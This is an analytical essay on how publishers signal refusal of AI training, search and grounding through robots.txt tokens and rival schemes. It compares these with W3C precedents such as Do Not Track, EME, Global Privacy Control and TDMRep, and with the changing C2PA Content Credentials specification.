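This signal refuses training at all four companies once they support it. It contains nothing about search, so the newspaper has to rely on ordinary search crawlers continuing to visit. It also contains nothing about grounding, but Google interprets it as covering grounding in the Gemini app. That interpretation doesn't extend to AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search.

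To come closer to what it wants, the newspaper has to add rules for individual companies. OpenAI, for instance, uses GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search in ChatGPT, as AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026) explains. A fuller file might be:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-Agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: ClaudeBot
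Disallow: /

User-Agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /
```

The last rule also removes the newspaper from ChatGPT's search, which may send it some readers. The editor then has to turn off Google's AI features in Search Console rather than in robots.txt. That setting doesn't affect a site's ordinary ranking, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, and it doesn't affect training either. For Microsoft, the editor has to mark individual pages.

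The newspaper therefore needs a file, an account setting and page tags to express a preference that AIPREF's format can state in one line. Until the companies support AIPREF, adding that line makes the file longer, because the newspaper has to keep its old crawler rules.

### Rival signals

Cloudflare's Content Signals can also express the newspaper's three wishes in a single line of robots.txt:

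```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

In Content Signals, "ai-input" covers feeding content to a model, including for grounding. A proposal to standardise Content Signals reached the IETF as an individual draft in October 2025, and IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) gives the draft's expiry date as 4 April 2026. So the line has no more formal standing than Kelley's token, and the four companies haven't made the promises about it that they made about the token.

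Cloudflare can benefit even if AI companies ignore its signal. Publishers whose stated wishes have no effect have a good reason to want crawlers blocked, and Cloudflare can do this because its customers' web traffic passes through its network. Cloudflare would also benefit if the signal succeeded, since site owners would be expressing their preferences in a format it designed.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the protocol that a publishers' collective released in December 2025, lets a site publish licence terms, which can include a price, so a publisher can offer to sell a use instead of only refusing it. The collective's publishers hope to be paid, and a shared format gives small ones a better chance of negotiating together. The content delivery networks that support RSL could block AI crawlers, which would give AI companies a reason to negotiate. A free opt-out from training is of limited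 use to RSL's sponsors because it may keep an article out of a model but brings in no money.

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used family of free licences, has proposed signals that attach conditions to AI use, such as giving credit. *Preference Signals for AI Data Use* shows how these signals could work as exceptions inside AIPREF's format. A site could refuse AI use in general but allow it for companies that credit the author. The policy token cannot express such conditions.

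Some groups think publishers already have enough control. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, opposes restrictions on crawling that it sees taking shape at the IETF. Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that crawling supports tools for finding, preserving and analysing public information. From that point of view, the token's narrow scope may be an advantage, because it doesn't affect archiving or research and isn't a request to stop fetching pages.

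### Whether crawlers obey

On the day of the announcements, no site used the token and no company honoured it. According to a recent figure, crawlers from the same four companies made about a billion requests in 30 days, only 0.15% of them for robots.txt files. This seems to suggest that the companies rarely check the file where they have promised to look for the token.

Abu-Fadel reports the figure in an article drafted with AI and edited by people. The figure comes from ScalePost, a company that tracks how AI systems use websites, and covers more than 50 publisher properties. It seems to have reached the article through an explainer in the trade publication Digiday. Abu-Fadel doesn't say how ScalePost chose the sites or identified the crawlers, and the count would miss crawlers that hide their identity.

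A low percentage of requests for robots.txt is compatible with good behaviour. Under RFC 9309, a crawler may cache the file but should normally not use the copy for more than 24 hours. If each of four companies checked robots.txt once a day at 50 sites, they would make 6,000 requests for it in 30 days, or 0.0006% of a billion. ScalePost's figure of 0.15% works out at 1.5 million, about 250 times as many. Because that figure is an average, one crawler could still never check the file, but the figure is not evidence that such a crawler exists.

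Requests for disallowed pages would be better evidence. If the newspaper blocks GPTBot and its server log then shows GPTBot fetching an article, OpenAI has broken the newspaper's rule, provided the visitor really was GPTBot. An independent researcher could repeat the test on thousands of sites.

Server logs can't show whether a company honours the token. A company that does may still fetch the article for search or grounding and leave it out of the training data afterwards, and the log entry would be the same if the company had ignored the token. To check, the newspaper would need to know what data a model was trained on, which AI companies rarely disclose in enough detail, and AIPREF's charter excludes auditing. Google-Extended already had this weakness, and the token extends it to four companies.

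A company could also keep its promise and still end up with the newspaper's text. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, points out that the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He called the token "window dressing", but thought it worth having as one control among many. Companies that did not join the announcement are free to ignore the token. Meta has not committed to it, although a spokesperson said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

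### Who chose the refusals

AIPREF had been working for almost 22 months without finishing its vocabulary when the four companies made their announcements. A publisher who had waited that long could reasonably welcome a tool with a Microsoft start date three months away. The companies did not invent their own definition of training, and sites can adopt their design without new software. The tool will be useful to publishers who care mainly about training if the companies keep their word.

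Springer criticised the companies for backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it, which he called "the antithesis" of the standards process. That is too strong as a general rule, because the IETF has always valued working implementations, and engineers often build software from unfinished drafts. But Kelley sent his draft to the mailing list on the same day the other companies publicly promised to support it, so publishers in the group had no chance to ask for changes before the largest AI companies had settled on the design.

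The token's scope matters more than the order of events. Cooper points out that the token has no equivalent for search, even though Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the whole web search market, both support it. The two companies could have given sites a simple way to allow search while refusing AI training. They could also have offered a shared way to refuse grounding, which publishers in AIPREF say is driving away their readers. A company that honors a refusal of training can still use current articles to answer questions, so refusing training interferes much less than refusing grounding would with the products that compete with publishers for visitors.

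Microsoft's separate control is the best evidence that the companies were not simply trying to stop publishers from refusing grounding. Microsoft seems to have provided it without being ordered to, even though it lets publishers opt out of a service that Microsoft sells. Google's control over AI answers in Search is weaker evidence, because the UK's competition regulator required it. Each control works only at the company that offers it, so publishers still have to manage grounding one company at a time.

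On the whole, the companies have provided a usable tool and have also decided which refusal publishers can make in a single step. There is no good evidence that they stalled AIPREF to gain this control, since other people raised many of the objections there. Still, the companies could deploy a signal without the group's consent, and publishers can't make an AI company honour one. OpenAI published a post titled *Fair use benefits everyone* on the same day it promised to honour the token. A company that believes it may train on public pages without permission can presumably change what it offers, as Microsoft is now doing with NoArchive.

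The IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, two weeks after the announcements. The token's status seems not to have changed at the meeting, since *One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) still described it as an individual draft on 28 November. AIPREF's co-chair Nottingham (2026) wrote to the group's mailing list about competition law on 25 November, in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*. Any standards group made up of competitors has to take care over this, and the question is an obvious one when four rivals support the same terms for using other companies' content.

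AIPREF can adopt the draft, merge it into the attachment draft or leave it alone. Its position will weaken as more sites add the token, because any change would then require site owners to edit their files again. One promising option is to use the mechanism Kelley describes, which has a separate token for each purpose. The group could define a token for AI use and ask the same four companies to honour it. They could hardly object that the format is too difficult to read, and their answer would be much better evidence of which refusals they are willing to accept.

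## Finished cases from the World Wide Web Consortium

Large companies have promised to honour a consent signal before. At a White House event in February 2012, the major browser makers agreed to build in Do Not Track, a setting people could use to ask websites not to track them. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of US advertising trade groups, promised to start work immediately on recognising browser signals. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013) notes that the DAA expected to finish within nine months. Nearly seven years after the event, W3C closed the project because too few companies had adopted the signal.

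Do Not Track is one of four W3C cases that can test claims about who prevails in standards work. The cases can show how one side got its way, but four are too few to show how often that happens, and two were unusually bitter. Advertising is also much easier to observe than AI training, because an investigator can visit a website with a privacy signal switched on and watch whether the page still contacts advertising companies.

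### Do Not Track

A browser with Do Not Track switched on added a short line to every request it sent. In W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), `DNT: 1` means the user prefers not to be tracked, and `DNT: 0` means the user prefers to allow tracking. If the user had made no choice, the browser left the line out, and websites could interpret its absence as they liked unless a law limited them.

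W3C specified the signal in one document and what a website had to do on receiving `DNT: 1` in a companion document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019). The working group had largely finished the signal by 2013, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but its members were still arguing over what the signal required.

The group's members disagreed first about who could turn on the Do Not Track signal. In June 2012 the group agreed that browsers should not send it by default. Days earlier, Microsoft had announced that Internet Explorer 10 would do so. Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* reports that in October the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) told its participants they need not honour the browser's automatic signal, which it said represented "browser-manufacturer choice". *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*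 (Tene and Hughes, 2014), which draws on interviews with people involved in the project, concludes that Microsoft's decision may have ended a process that had already stalled.

The advertisers reasonably objected that a signal software sends automatically is weak evidence of what a person wants. Shane Wiley of Yahoo pointed out that antivirus programs and Wi-Fi routers could also insert it. The advertisers were also worried about how common the signal was becoming. In July 2013 Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau told the group that members were seeing it from 20–25% of users and expected it to approach 50% soon. He said the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out, but no longer was.

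The DAA's own opt-out had fewer than 2 million users in April 2013, less than 1% of the US population. Advertisers lost little by honouring so few refusals, but doing the same for half of all users would have threatened their business. A voluntary promise to respect a signal may therefore last only while few people use the signal.

Microsoft (2015) later announced that it would stop turning Do Not Track on by default, citing the wording of the W3C's latest draft. Advertisers still did not adopt the signal widely, so the default can't have been the only obstacle.

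#### The meaning of "tracking"

The group also spent years defining "tracking". The draft it considered in June 2013 defined tracking as keeping or using, after a page had loaded, any record that could be linked to a person or device. The draft then listed permitted uses. If someone read several florists' websites and one page about off-road vehicles, an advertising company that received `DNT: 1` could not keep a profile of those interests to choose advertisements.

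The DAA proposed a definition limited to browsing history, meaning the addresses or domains a person had visited. Under this definition, a company could delete the list of websites but keep a score for each interest. Wiley gave the example of a browser that scored 14 for buying flowers and 4 for off-road vehicles. The company could still use those scores to target advertisements at a person who had sent `DNT: 1`.

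Privacy advocates objected to the DAA's text, as did David Singer of Apple and the Online Publishers Association, whose members sold advertising. In July 2013 the group's co-chairs, Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, rejected the text and kept the June draft as the basis for further work. The advertising industry was powerful and had many people in the group, but it lost the main argument about wording.

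#### Who left, and who got their way

Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped propose the original signal, resigned two weeks after the co-chairs' decision. In his resignation letter (2013), he counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails. The group had planned to reach its last call in January 2012 and was now 18 months late. The June draft had not united the remaining members, since both privacy groups and advertisers had attacked it.

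Swire left in August to join a presidential review of intelligence agencies. The DAA withdrew on 17 September. Its managing director, Mastria (2013), complained that the group had still not defined "tracking" and that Swire had ignored W3C's procedures. The DAA said it would set up its own forum on browser signals, and in 2014 it asked W3C to drop the project (Associations Now, 2014).

Mayer later told Tene and Hughes that the advertising groups had packed the committee to make any agreement they disliked almost impossible. The DAA did attend alongside its own member associations and many of their member companies. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, argued that the industry was better off with no agreement, because companies could keep tracking people while the group talked. Mayer and Hanff were both on the losing side, but their claims fit the outcome.

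The industry was also divided. Some companies told Tene and Hughes that they worried more about competitors using the standard to gain an advantage than about privacy advocates. Others thought a few multinationals had captured the process at the expense of smaller firms. Mayer and Mastria, who agreed on very little, both complained that nobody knew how the group made decisions.

The final specification defines "tracking" fairly broadly. The term covers collecting data about a person's activity in several contexts and using anything derived from that data elsewhere, which seems to include the flower score. By then all the major browsers could send the signal. Advertisers had failed to get their definition adopted, but they could ignore the standard because it was voluntary.

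W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. Jia (2019) wrote in the closing notice that adoption had not proceeded. W3C published the specification as a Note, a final document that is not a standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari in February 2019, according to the University of Oxford (2020), which adds that trackers could use the setting itself to help identify a browser. It also notes that news outlets and other websites depended on advertising revenue. Some publishers that now want AI companies to honour their signals would have lost money if websites had honoured this one.

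### Encrypted Media Extensions

In 2017 W3C approved Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) as a standard, although nearly a third of voting members opposed it. EME is an interface that lets a browser play copy-protected video, such as a film on Netflix. The browser passes the encrypted video to a separate program called a content decryption module, which is usually proprietary. EME standardises how the browser and the module communicate, but not the module itself.

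Many critics rejected copy protection on principle. Security researchers objected more specifically that US law restricts breaking copy protection, so they could be sued for examining a decryption module for flaws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), then a W3C member, wanted companies to sign a covenant not to use such laws against people doing legitimate security research. *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* (Pitts, 2017) is a formal objection from the Ethereum Foundation, another member, and cites the security research of the foundation's own staff.

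Tim Berners-Lee, who still decided such disputes as Director, approved EME on 6 July without a covenant. In the decision, quoted in InfoQ (2017), he argued that users would be better off with EME than with other platforms, partly because of security, privacy and accessibility. If W3C had refused to publish the interface, film companies could have moved their video into separate apps or browser plug-ins that W3C did not control.

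EFF appealed. It argued that W3C had never asked its members whether they wanted a covenant, and that Berners-Lee should not have overruled so many objections without doing so. The appeal led to a vote of the membership:

| Vote | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve EME | 58.4% |
| Oppose | 30.8% |
| Abstain | 10.8% |

HTML Goodies' *W3C Recommends DRM Standard for HTML5* (2017) gives these figures as shares of W3C's members. They add up to 100% with abstentions included, so they presumably cover only the members that voted. Excluding abstentions, about 65% voted in favour, which is a clear majority but not consensus, since many members objected.

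W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned. W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, called the argument one of the most divisive in the organisation's history, according to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*. Microsoft, Netflix, NBCUniversal and the Motion Picture Association of America were among those that welcomed the standard. ETCentric's *W3C Officially Recommends EME Spec for DRM Protection* notes that the association had joined W3C to help standardise copy protection for video.

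Each member organisation had one vote regardless of its size, so the size of the large companies alone does not explain the result. Other members may have accepted Berners-Lee's argument, or thought that W3C could not stop a technology that browser makers wanted. The objectors had very little to bargain with, because browsers could play protected films without EFF's cooperation. Advertisers had more leverage over Do Not Track, which could not work unless they cooperated.

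A covenant would also have required settling whether a film company might sue a researcher, which engineers didn't need to do to finish the interface. Once the interface worked, its supporters had no technical reason to accept a legal promise as a condition for publication. EFF might have had more leverage if W3C had made the covenant a condition before the work began, though supporters could then have taken the work elsewhere.

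### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) closely resembles Do Not Track. A browser sends the user's privacy preference as one extra line with each request, and a website can also read it through a script. The main difference is that California law requires many businesses to act on GPC.

| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Line the browser sends | `DNT: 1` | `Sec-GPC: 1` |
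| Property a script reads | `navigator.doNotTrack` | `navigator.globalPrivacyControl` |
| What the user refuses | Tracking | In California, the sale and sharing of personal information |
| Who settles the meaning | A W3C working group | Legislators, regulators and courts |
| Cost of ignoring it | None under the standard | Possible investigation and penalty |

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information. California first penalised a company for ignoring Global Privacy Control (GPC) in August 2022, before W3C had approved any standard for the signal. The company, the cosmetics retailer Sephora, paid $1.2 million. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a law firm, Sephora had not told customers that it sold their data, had not processed opt-outs sent through GPC and had not fixed the problems within the 30 days allowed.

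The case also settled what counts as a sale of data. Sephora had given data to other companies in exchange for analytics and advertising services, and the state's attorney general treated this as a sale. The Do Not Track group had spent years on a similar question because it needed agreement from the companies the definition would restrict, whereas the attorney general could bring a case without Sephora's agreement.

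Later cases have dealt with how well opt-outs work. By February 2026 the attorney general had reached seven settlements under the Act, and Lowenstein Sandler sees a shift from asking whether a company offered an opt-out to testing whether its systems carried it out. Disney settled that month for $2.75 million. Its streaming services accepted GPC, but its various opt-outs worked only in part. When a person filled in its web form, for example, Disney stopped using their data on its own advertising platform but continued to share it with outside advertising companies, according to Mondaq. Cooley (2026), another law firm, says the attorney general's priorities include making companies honour GPC and apply opt-outs across a customer's related devices and services.

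Enforcement now extends beyond California. In September 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that ignored GPC, as Frankfurt Kurnit (2025) reports. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, adds Montana, Oregon and Texas to the states that recognise such signals. California will require every browser to include a control for sending them from 2027, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026). Browsers could include the control but leave it switched off, so the old argument about defaults could return.

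#### What the law changed

Legal backing made it riskier for companies to refuse to cooperate. The DAA could leave the Do Not Track group and lose nothing, but an advertiser has to follow California law as long as it does business there. A company that dislikes the law's definition of a sale has to persuade legislators to change it or win in court.

Some of GPC's greater success may come from two other differences between the signals. GPC is a narrower request than Do Not Track was, because a website that keeps data for its own use may not be selling or sharing it. It also arrived after companies had begun building systems to comply with privacy laws.

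The history of Do Not Track in Europe suggests that a strict privacy law isn't enough by itself. If a law grants a right without saying which signal counts, companies have more room to dispute whether they must obey a particular one. W3C extended the group's charter so that members could discuss using the signal to manage consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation took effect in May 2018, and W3C closed the group eight months later for lack of adoption. By contrast, officials in California treated a particular signal as a valid refusal and penalised companies that ignored it.

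Even in California, the results are modest. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes compliance as improving steadily but slowly. Paul Weiss (2026) puts the state's privacy penalties at more than $4.22 million for the first quarter of 2026. Disney's settlement would account for about two-thirds of that. These sums are small for the largest companies, although a settlement can also force a company to rebuild its systems.

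Advertisers can no longer disregard a refusal in California, but their industry still designs much of the technology that passes people's choices from one company to another. A website that receives GPC has to tell its advertising partners about the refusal. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) describes the formats that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry-funded standards organisation, has produced for this. The Bureau released the latest, the Global Privacy Platform, in 2023 to replace a collection of regional formats.

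The comparison suggests that a regulator recognising one specific AI consent signal could matter more than another year of work on the signal's wording. The policy token now depends mostly on promises by four companies, as Do Not Track once depended on promises by the DAA. It might gain more force in Europe if officials or courts accept it as a valid reservation of rights under copyright law.

### The TDM Reservation Protocol

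European publishers wrote their own signal, TDMRep, to fit that copyright law. It came from a W3C community group and lets sites opt out of text and data mining. The basic instruction is `tdm-reservation: 1`, which a site can send with a page or put in a separate file. A site can also link to a policy that explains how to obtain a licence.

Laurent Le Meur of EDRLab, the digital reading organisation, edited the specification. In an email to the group, Le Meur (2021) reported removing a third possible value, so a site could choose only 1 for reserved or 0 for not reserved.

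This simplicity is a problem for the newspaper that wants to stay in search results but refuse AI training. TDMRep expresses the right as the EU directive defines it, which covers text and data mining in general. The newspaper could say in its linked policy that it allows search but not AI training, but a crawler would need to understand the policy as well as the number.

The group released its final report on 16 February 2022. W3C (2022) announced that the group would now focus on promoting the protocol to the European Commission, publishers and organisations that mine data. Less than three hours later, Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe asked whether a working group would turn the report into a formal standard. He did not see how anyone could reasonably ask companies to implement a document that was not one (Rosenthol, 2022).

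Rosenthol's objection was reasonable but has proved only partly right. Both GPC and the policy token gained support without a finished standard, but California's attorney general backed GPC and four large AI companies backed the token. TDMRep had support from publishers, who send the signal, but no comparable commitment from the companies that receive it.

The protocol has remained a community group report through its third version. W3C's *Final Specification Licensing Commitments for TDM Reservation Protocol, version 3* lists no companies that have made final commitments to license any patents the specification might need. The legal risk is probably small for such a simple format, but a cautious company could cite it as a reason to wait.

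Researchers can measure publishers' use of TDMRep by checking a sample of websites for it. A high count would show that publishers want to reserve their rights, but not that AI companies comply. Do Not Track failed even though every major browser supported it, so how widely a signal is sent is a poor measure of its success.

TDMRep's legal position is stronger than Do Not Track's was in the United States but weaker than GPC's in California. EU law already grants the right to refuse, and the Commission's planned list of protocols could settle whether `tdm-reservation: 1` is a suitable way to exercise that right. The community group's 2022 decision to spend its time persuading the Commission may therefore matter more than any later change to the specification.

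W3C's other AI work includes the Web Neural Network API, an interface that lets a web page run an AI model on the visitor's device. It does not cover whether a publisher has agreed to let its content be used for training.

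## The specification history of Content Credentials

In April 2023, C2PA added a training opt-out to Content Credentials, its signed records of a media file's history. This gave publishers who wanted to refuse AI training an alternative to TDMRep. C2PA removed the opt-out in January 2024, in a version that also took named people out of the core format and created an official list of trusted certificate issuers. The published versions show what changed and when, but usually not who asked for the changes.

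### From the camera to the reader

Suppose the newspaper sends a photographer to the council vote with a camera that supports Content Credentials. When she takes a picture, the camera records statements about it, called assertions. They might give the camera's model, include a thumbnail and state that the camera created the image. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions but requires only two, a list of actions and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so changing even one pixel produces a different code.

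The camera then signs the assertions with a secret key, which a company called a certificate authority has certified. In C2PA's December 2025 specification, *Content Credentials*, trust in the whole record depends on the identity of the signer, normally the company that made the camera or software. A reader who accepts the signature is therefore relying on a company such as Sony to have built a camera that records the facts correctly, and not on the photographer's honesty.

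When an editor at the newspaper crops the picture, the editing program adds a second signed record, which lists the crop and refers back to the original photograph and its credential. The editor can redact some of the camera's assertions, for example to hide a location, but the new record shows what type of information is missing. Nobody may redact the list of actions or the hash.

When the picture reaches a reader, a program called a verifier recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. If everything matches, the reader learns which tool signed the picture and what that tool recorded about it. A genuine photograph of a staged vote would also pass, because the checks don't test whether the event was staged.

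Websites often delete credentials when they resize images, so C2PA also supports invisible watermarks. A watermark carries an identifier that a verifier can use to find a copy of the credential in an online repository. A verifier can also use a fingerprint, a code calculated from what the image looks like, which survives small changes but can match the wrong picture. C2PA recommends that a person check any credential found through a fingerprint. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft review, treats signed records, watermarks and fingerprints as three separate ways of telling camera footage from AI output.

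Someone's choice affects who is believed at each of these steps:

| Step | Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Which optional assertions to include | The toolmaker, and the user if there is a setting |
| Signing | Which tools can get a trusted certificate | C2PA and the certificate authorities it approves |
| Editing | What to redact | The editor |
| Storing a copy | Who can search for it, and whether its creator can delete it | The repository's operator |
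| Verifying | Which trust lists to accept | The verifier's maker |
| Display | Whether to keep the credential and show it | The website or platform |

In April 2023, C2PA wrote that creators and publishers "always have control" over whether a file includes provenance data and which pieces it includes. In the current text, C2PA only encourages toolmakers to let them control "certain provenance data". This is more realistic, since a specification can't make a camera company add a setting, but it gives creators less assurance of control.

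### The training opt-out

The October 2022 specification from C2PA had no section on AI training. Version 1.3 added one the following April, although C2PA left it out of that version's list of changes. Creators could now mark four uses of a file as allowed, not allowed or constrained:

- data mining, which means extracting text or data to find patterns;
- AI inference, which means giving the file to a trained model to get a result;
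- training a generative model;
- training any other model, such as one that recognises objects.

"Constrained" meant that permission came with conditions, such as a licence. A company that could not find out the conditions had to treat "constrained" as a refusal.

The entry for inference would have covered much of what publishers now call grounding. So in 2023 the newspaper could refuse training and grounding separately for a single photograph, a distinction that AIPREF is still trying to agree on. The refusal was also part of the file, so any site that copied the photograph with its credential intact copied the refusal too. A robots.txt file, by contrast, covers only the site it is on.

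In January 2024, version 2.0 removed the assertion that stated whether an asset could be used for training. A month later, Rosenthol of Adobe was still promoting C2PA to the TDMRep group for that purpose. Giulia Marangoni, who wrote from an address at the Italian publishers' association, had already asked him where the opt-out had gone. He did not explain until Le Meur, TDMRep's editor, repeated her question. Rosenthol then apologised and said that it had moved to a new group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership, and that "everything remains the same technically."

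That was nearly true. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) keeps the four uses and the three answers. But the group changed the label prefix from `c2pa.` to `cawg.` because it is separate from C2PA and could not use C2PA's labels. Software that looks only for the old label will miss refusals under the new one. Le Meur also pointed out that the new group's leader, Eric Scouten, worked for Adobe. Rosenthol agreed and said C2PA wanted more outside groups to build extensions like this.

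The move confused even officials, and in January 2026 C2PA had to correct an EU consultation that referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions". C2PA (2026) explained that its specification has no standard assertion for text and data mining or digital rights management, and that it had publicly called such technologies "not in scope". It added that third parties can extend the format to meet needs the core specification doesn't address.

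This explanation is weak, because C2PA evidently thought the subject was in scope in 2023. The version history offers a better one. Since a "philosophical change" in version 2.0, the signer vouches for what a device or program did. A camera can reliably record that it took a picture, but it can't determine whether the photographer, her agency or the newspaper has the right to refuse AI training. The specification now separates assertions that a signer creates from those it gathers from someone else. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, all created assertions are attributed to the signer. A photographer's refusal would normally be a gathered assertion, so the camera company would pass it on without vouching for it.

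There is reason to doubt that C2PA's members removed the opt-out assertion to make it easier to train their own models. Adobe and Microsoft, which both develop generative AI, were on the steering committee at the time, but Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined only after version 2.0 came out. Rosenthol told the TDMRep group that he had designed the assertion himself, and it would be odd for Adobe's staff to write the opt-out, promote it and then lead the group that took it over if the company had wanted to get rid of it. The removal still suits AI companies, because a refusal outside the core specification is easier to overlook.

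In July 2026, IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* reported finding the CAWG version of the assertion in images from only one of 502 news publishers, IPTC itself. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which now hosts CAWG, has ratified version 1.1, and anyone who wants to change the text must first join the foundation. The opt-out could still gain legal weight in Europe because, according to IPTC, it is a candidate for the European Commission's list of agreed opt-outs, which was expected in late 2026.

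### Names and locations

Early versions of the format could hold a lot of personal information. The April 2023 specification included ways to record "who created or changed an asset", and its examples included a photographer's name, exact GPS coordinates and the name of the woman in the picture. These details were optional, and the signer could use a pseudonym or stay anonymous. But a toolmaker could include such details by default, and a journalist in a hurry might not check.

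The human rights group WITNESS warned in its 2019 report, *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, that tools for proving authenticity could also be used to surveil people, and could exclude those unable to use them safely. An activist who films police violence may need to prove that the video is real without revealing who filmed it. If audiences come to expect a name, an authentic video without one could look suspicious.

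Version 2.0 addressed much of this concern. C2PA stopped using the word "actor" for people and organisations, removed identified humans from the information attached to assertions, and dropped the section on personal digital credentials. The introduction now covers how a file was made and changed, but no longer who did it. The version history does not attribute the change to WITNESS or anyone else. C2PA also had a practical reason for the change, since certifying a camera model is much easier than checking every photographer's identity.

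Work on identity then moved to the Creator Assertions Working Group, as the training opt-out had. The group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets someone prove control of a digital identity and state their role in making a file. Keeping identity separate is sensible for people who want anonymity, because a tool can follow the core specification without asking for a name. But the separation can't stop a government or a platform from demanding the identity assertion.

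The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, which examines the trust models of both C2PA and the new group, shows that removing names is not enough to protect privacy. The Forum points out that products built on the format can automatically record precise locations and details about creators. Even a credential without either could expose someone. If a phone signed every picture with its own unique certificate, anyone with two of an activist's pictures could tell that they came from the same phone.

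Watermarks also create a risk, because they are designed to recover metadata that has been removed. A journalist might delete the credential from a photograph to protect a source, and a watermark could then lead a stranger to a stored copy of it. C2PA guidance recommends that repositories let creators remove or redact their records, and it describes storage as opt-in. But repository operators set their own privacy policies, so creators' protection depends on which repository their tool uses.

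The core signature now identifies a photographer's equipment, so readers will see the photographer's name only if the verifier also reads the identity assertion. Large news organisations can use a separate IPTC list of verified news publishers, which doesn't cover freelancers. IPTC has added Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ to that list.

### The trust list and small toolmakers

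A trust list is necessary because anyone can create a certificate. Without a list, a forger could create a certificate in the name of a well-known camera company, sign a fake photograph with it and pass the mathematical checks. Somebody therefore has to decide which certificates to trust, and since version 2.0 C2PA has done this through its own default list.

C2PA runs the list through a conformance programme. Scott Perry, who helped design the programme, described it in a talk summarised in Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Google's NotebookLM wrote the summary, and Perry checked it. C2PA's steering committee governs the programme, and a task force handles applications. Perry said that C2PA had published a specification but could not control how people used it. At the launch, planned for June 2025, companies would declare that their own products met the requirements,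 because C2PA had no way to check. Independent assessment was to come later. Perry also co-chairs the Creator Assertions Working Group, which is formally separate from C2PA but shares some of its leading people.

Until the end of 2025, developers had the easier option of buying a certificate from any authority and asking for it to be added to an interim list, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* explains. Adobe founded the initiative, which also maintains open-source tools for the format. The interim list closed to new certificates on 1 January 2026. According to the initiative's *Trust lists*, existing certificates work until they expire, and pictures signed with them in time remain valid under the old rules. But C2PA encourages verifiers to show users the difference between old and new credentials, so a picture that was fully trusted in 2025 may now appear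 with a lower status.

According to DigiCert (2026), a certificate authority, a toolmaker must complete a technical and security evaluation and a legal agreement with C2PA before it can obtain a certificate from an approved authority. The specification is free to use, but C2PA says the price of a certificate depends on the authority and on the product's assurance level, a grade for how well it protects its signing key and data. In 2025 Perry also mentioned plans to charge for the programme.

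Some small developers may pay nothing for the certificate. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove, the head of the certificate authority SSL.com, says he wants someone building a capture tool in a spare room to have the same access as a platform with a nine-figure budget. The company has a commercial interest in attracting customers early, but the offer could still help. Developers would still have to complete the evaluation and the legal work, which may well be a greater burden for a volunteer than the price of a certificate.

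Signing is particularly difficult for open-source software because its developers publish the code but must keep the signing key secret. If they put the key in the code, anyone could use it to sign a fake. They can instead run a signing service, which somebody has to pay for and protect, or leave each user to find a certificate. If another group modifies the program, C2PA may well treat the result as a new product that needs its own approval.

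Suppose a volunteer builds a free camera app for activists and signs its pictures with a home-made certificate. A verifier could confirm that nobody had altered a picture since the app signed it, but also report that it did not recognise the signer. Many readers would take this as a warning about the picture itself. A picture of the same scene from an approved phone would not get this notice, even though nobody had altered either file.

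Verifiers can add other lists, such as IPTC's list for publishers. A coalition of human rights groups could certify the activists' app in the same way, but this would help only if the verifiers people use accepted its list, and most users will probably never change the default.

### What survives publication

IPTC's monthly crawl is a useful check on how many credentials reach readers. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found them in 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 news publishers in November 2026, or about 40 images. In July the figure was 0.22%, or 15 of 6,845. The July results in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) are detailed enough to show what those 15 images were:

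| Signer | Images |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 |
| IPTC | 4 |
| Adobe | 3 |
| Canva | 2 |

None of the 15 images had a camera maker's signature. The largest group had OpenAI's signature and was presumably AI-generated. The four from IPTC were on IPTC's own website. Thirteen images passed validation. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network compresses an image again.

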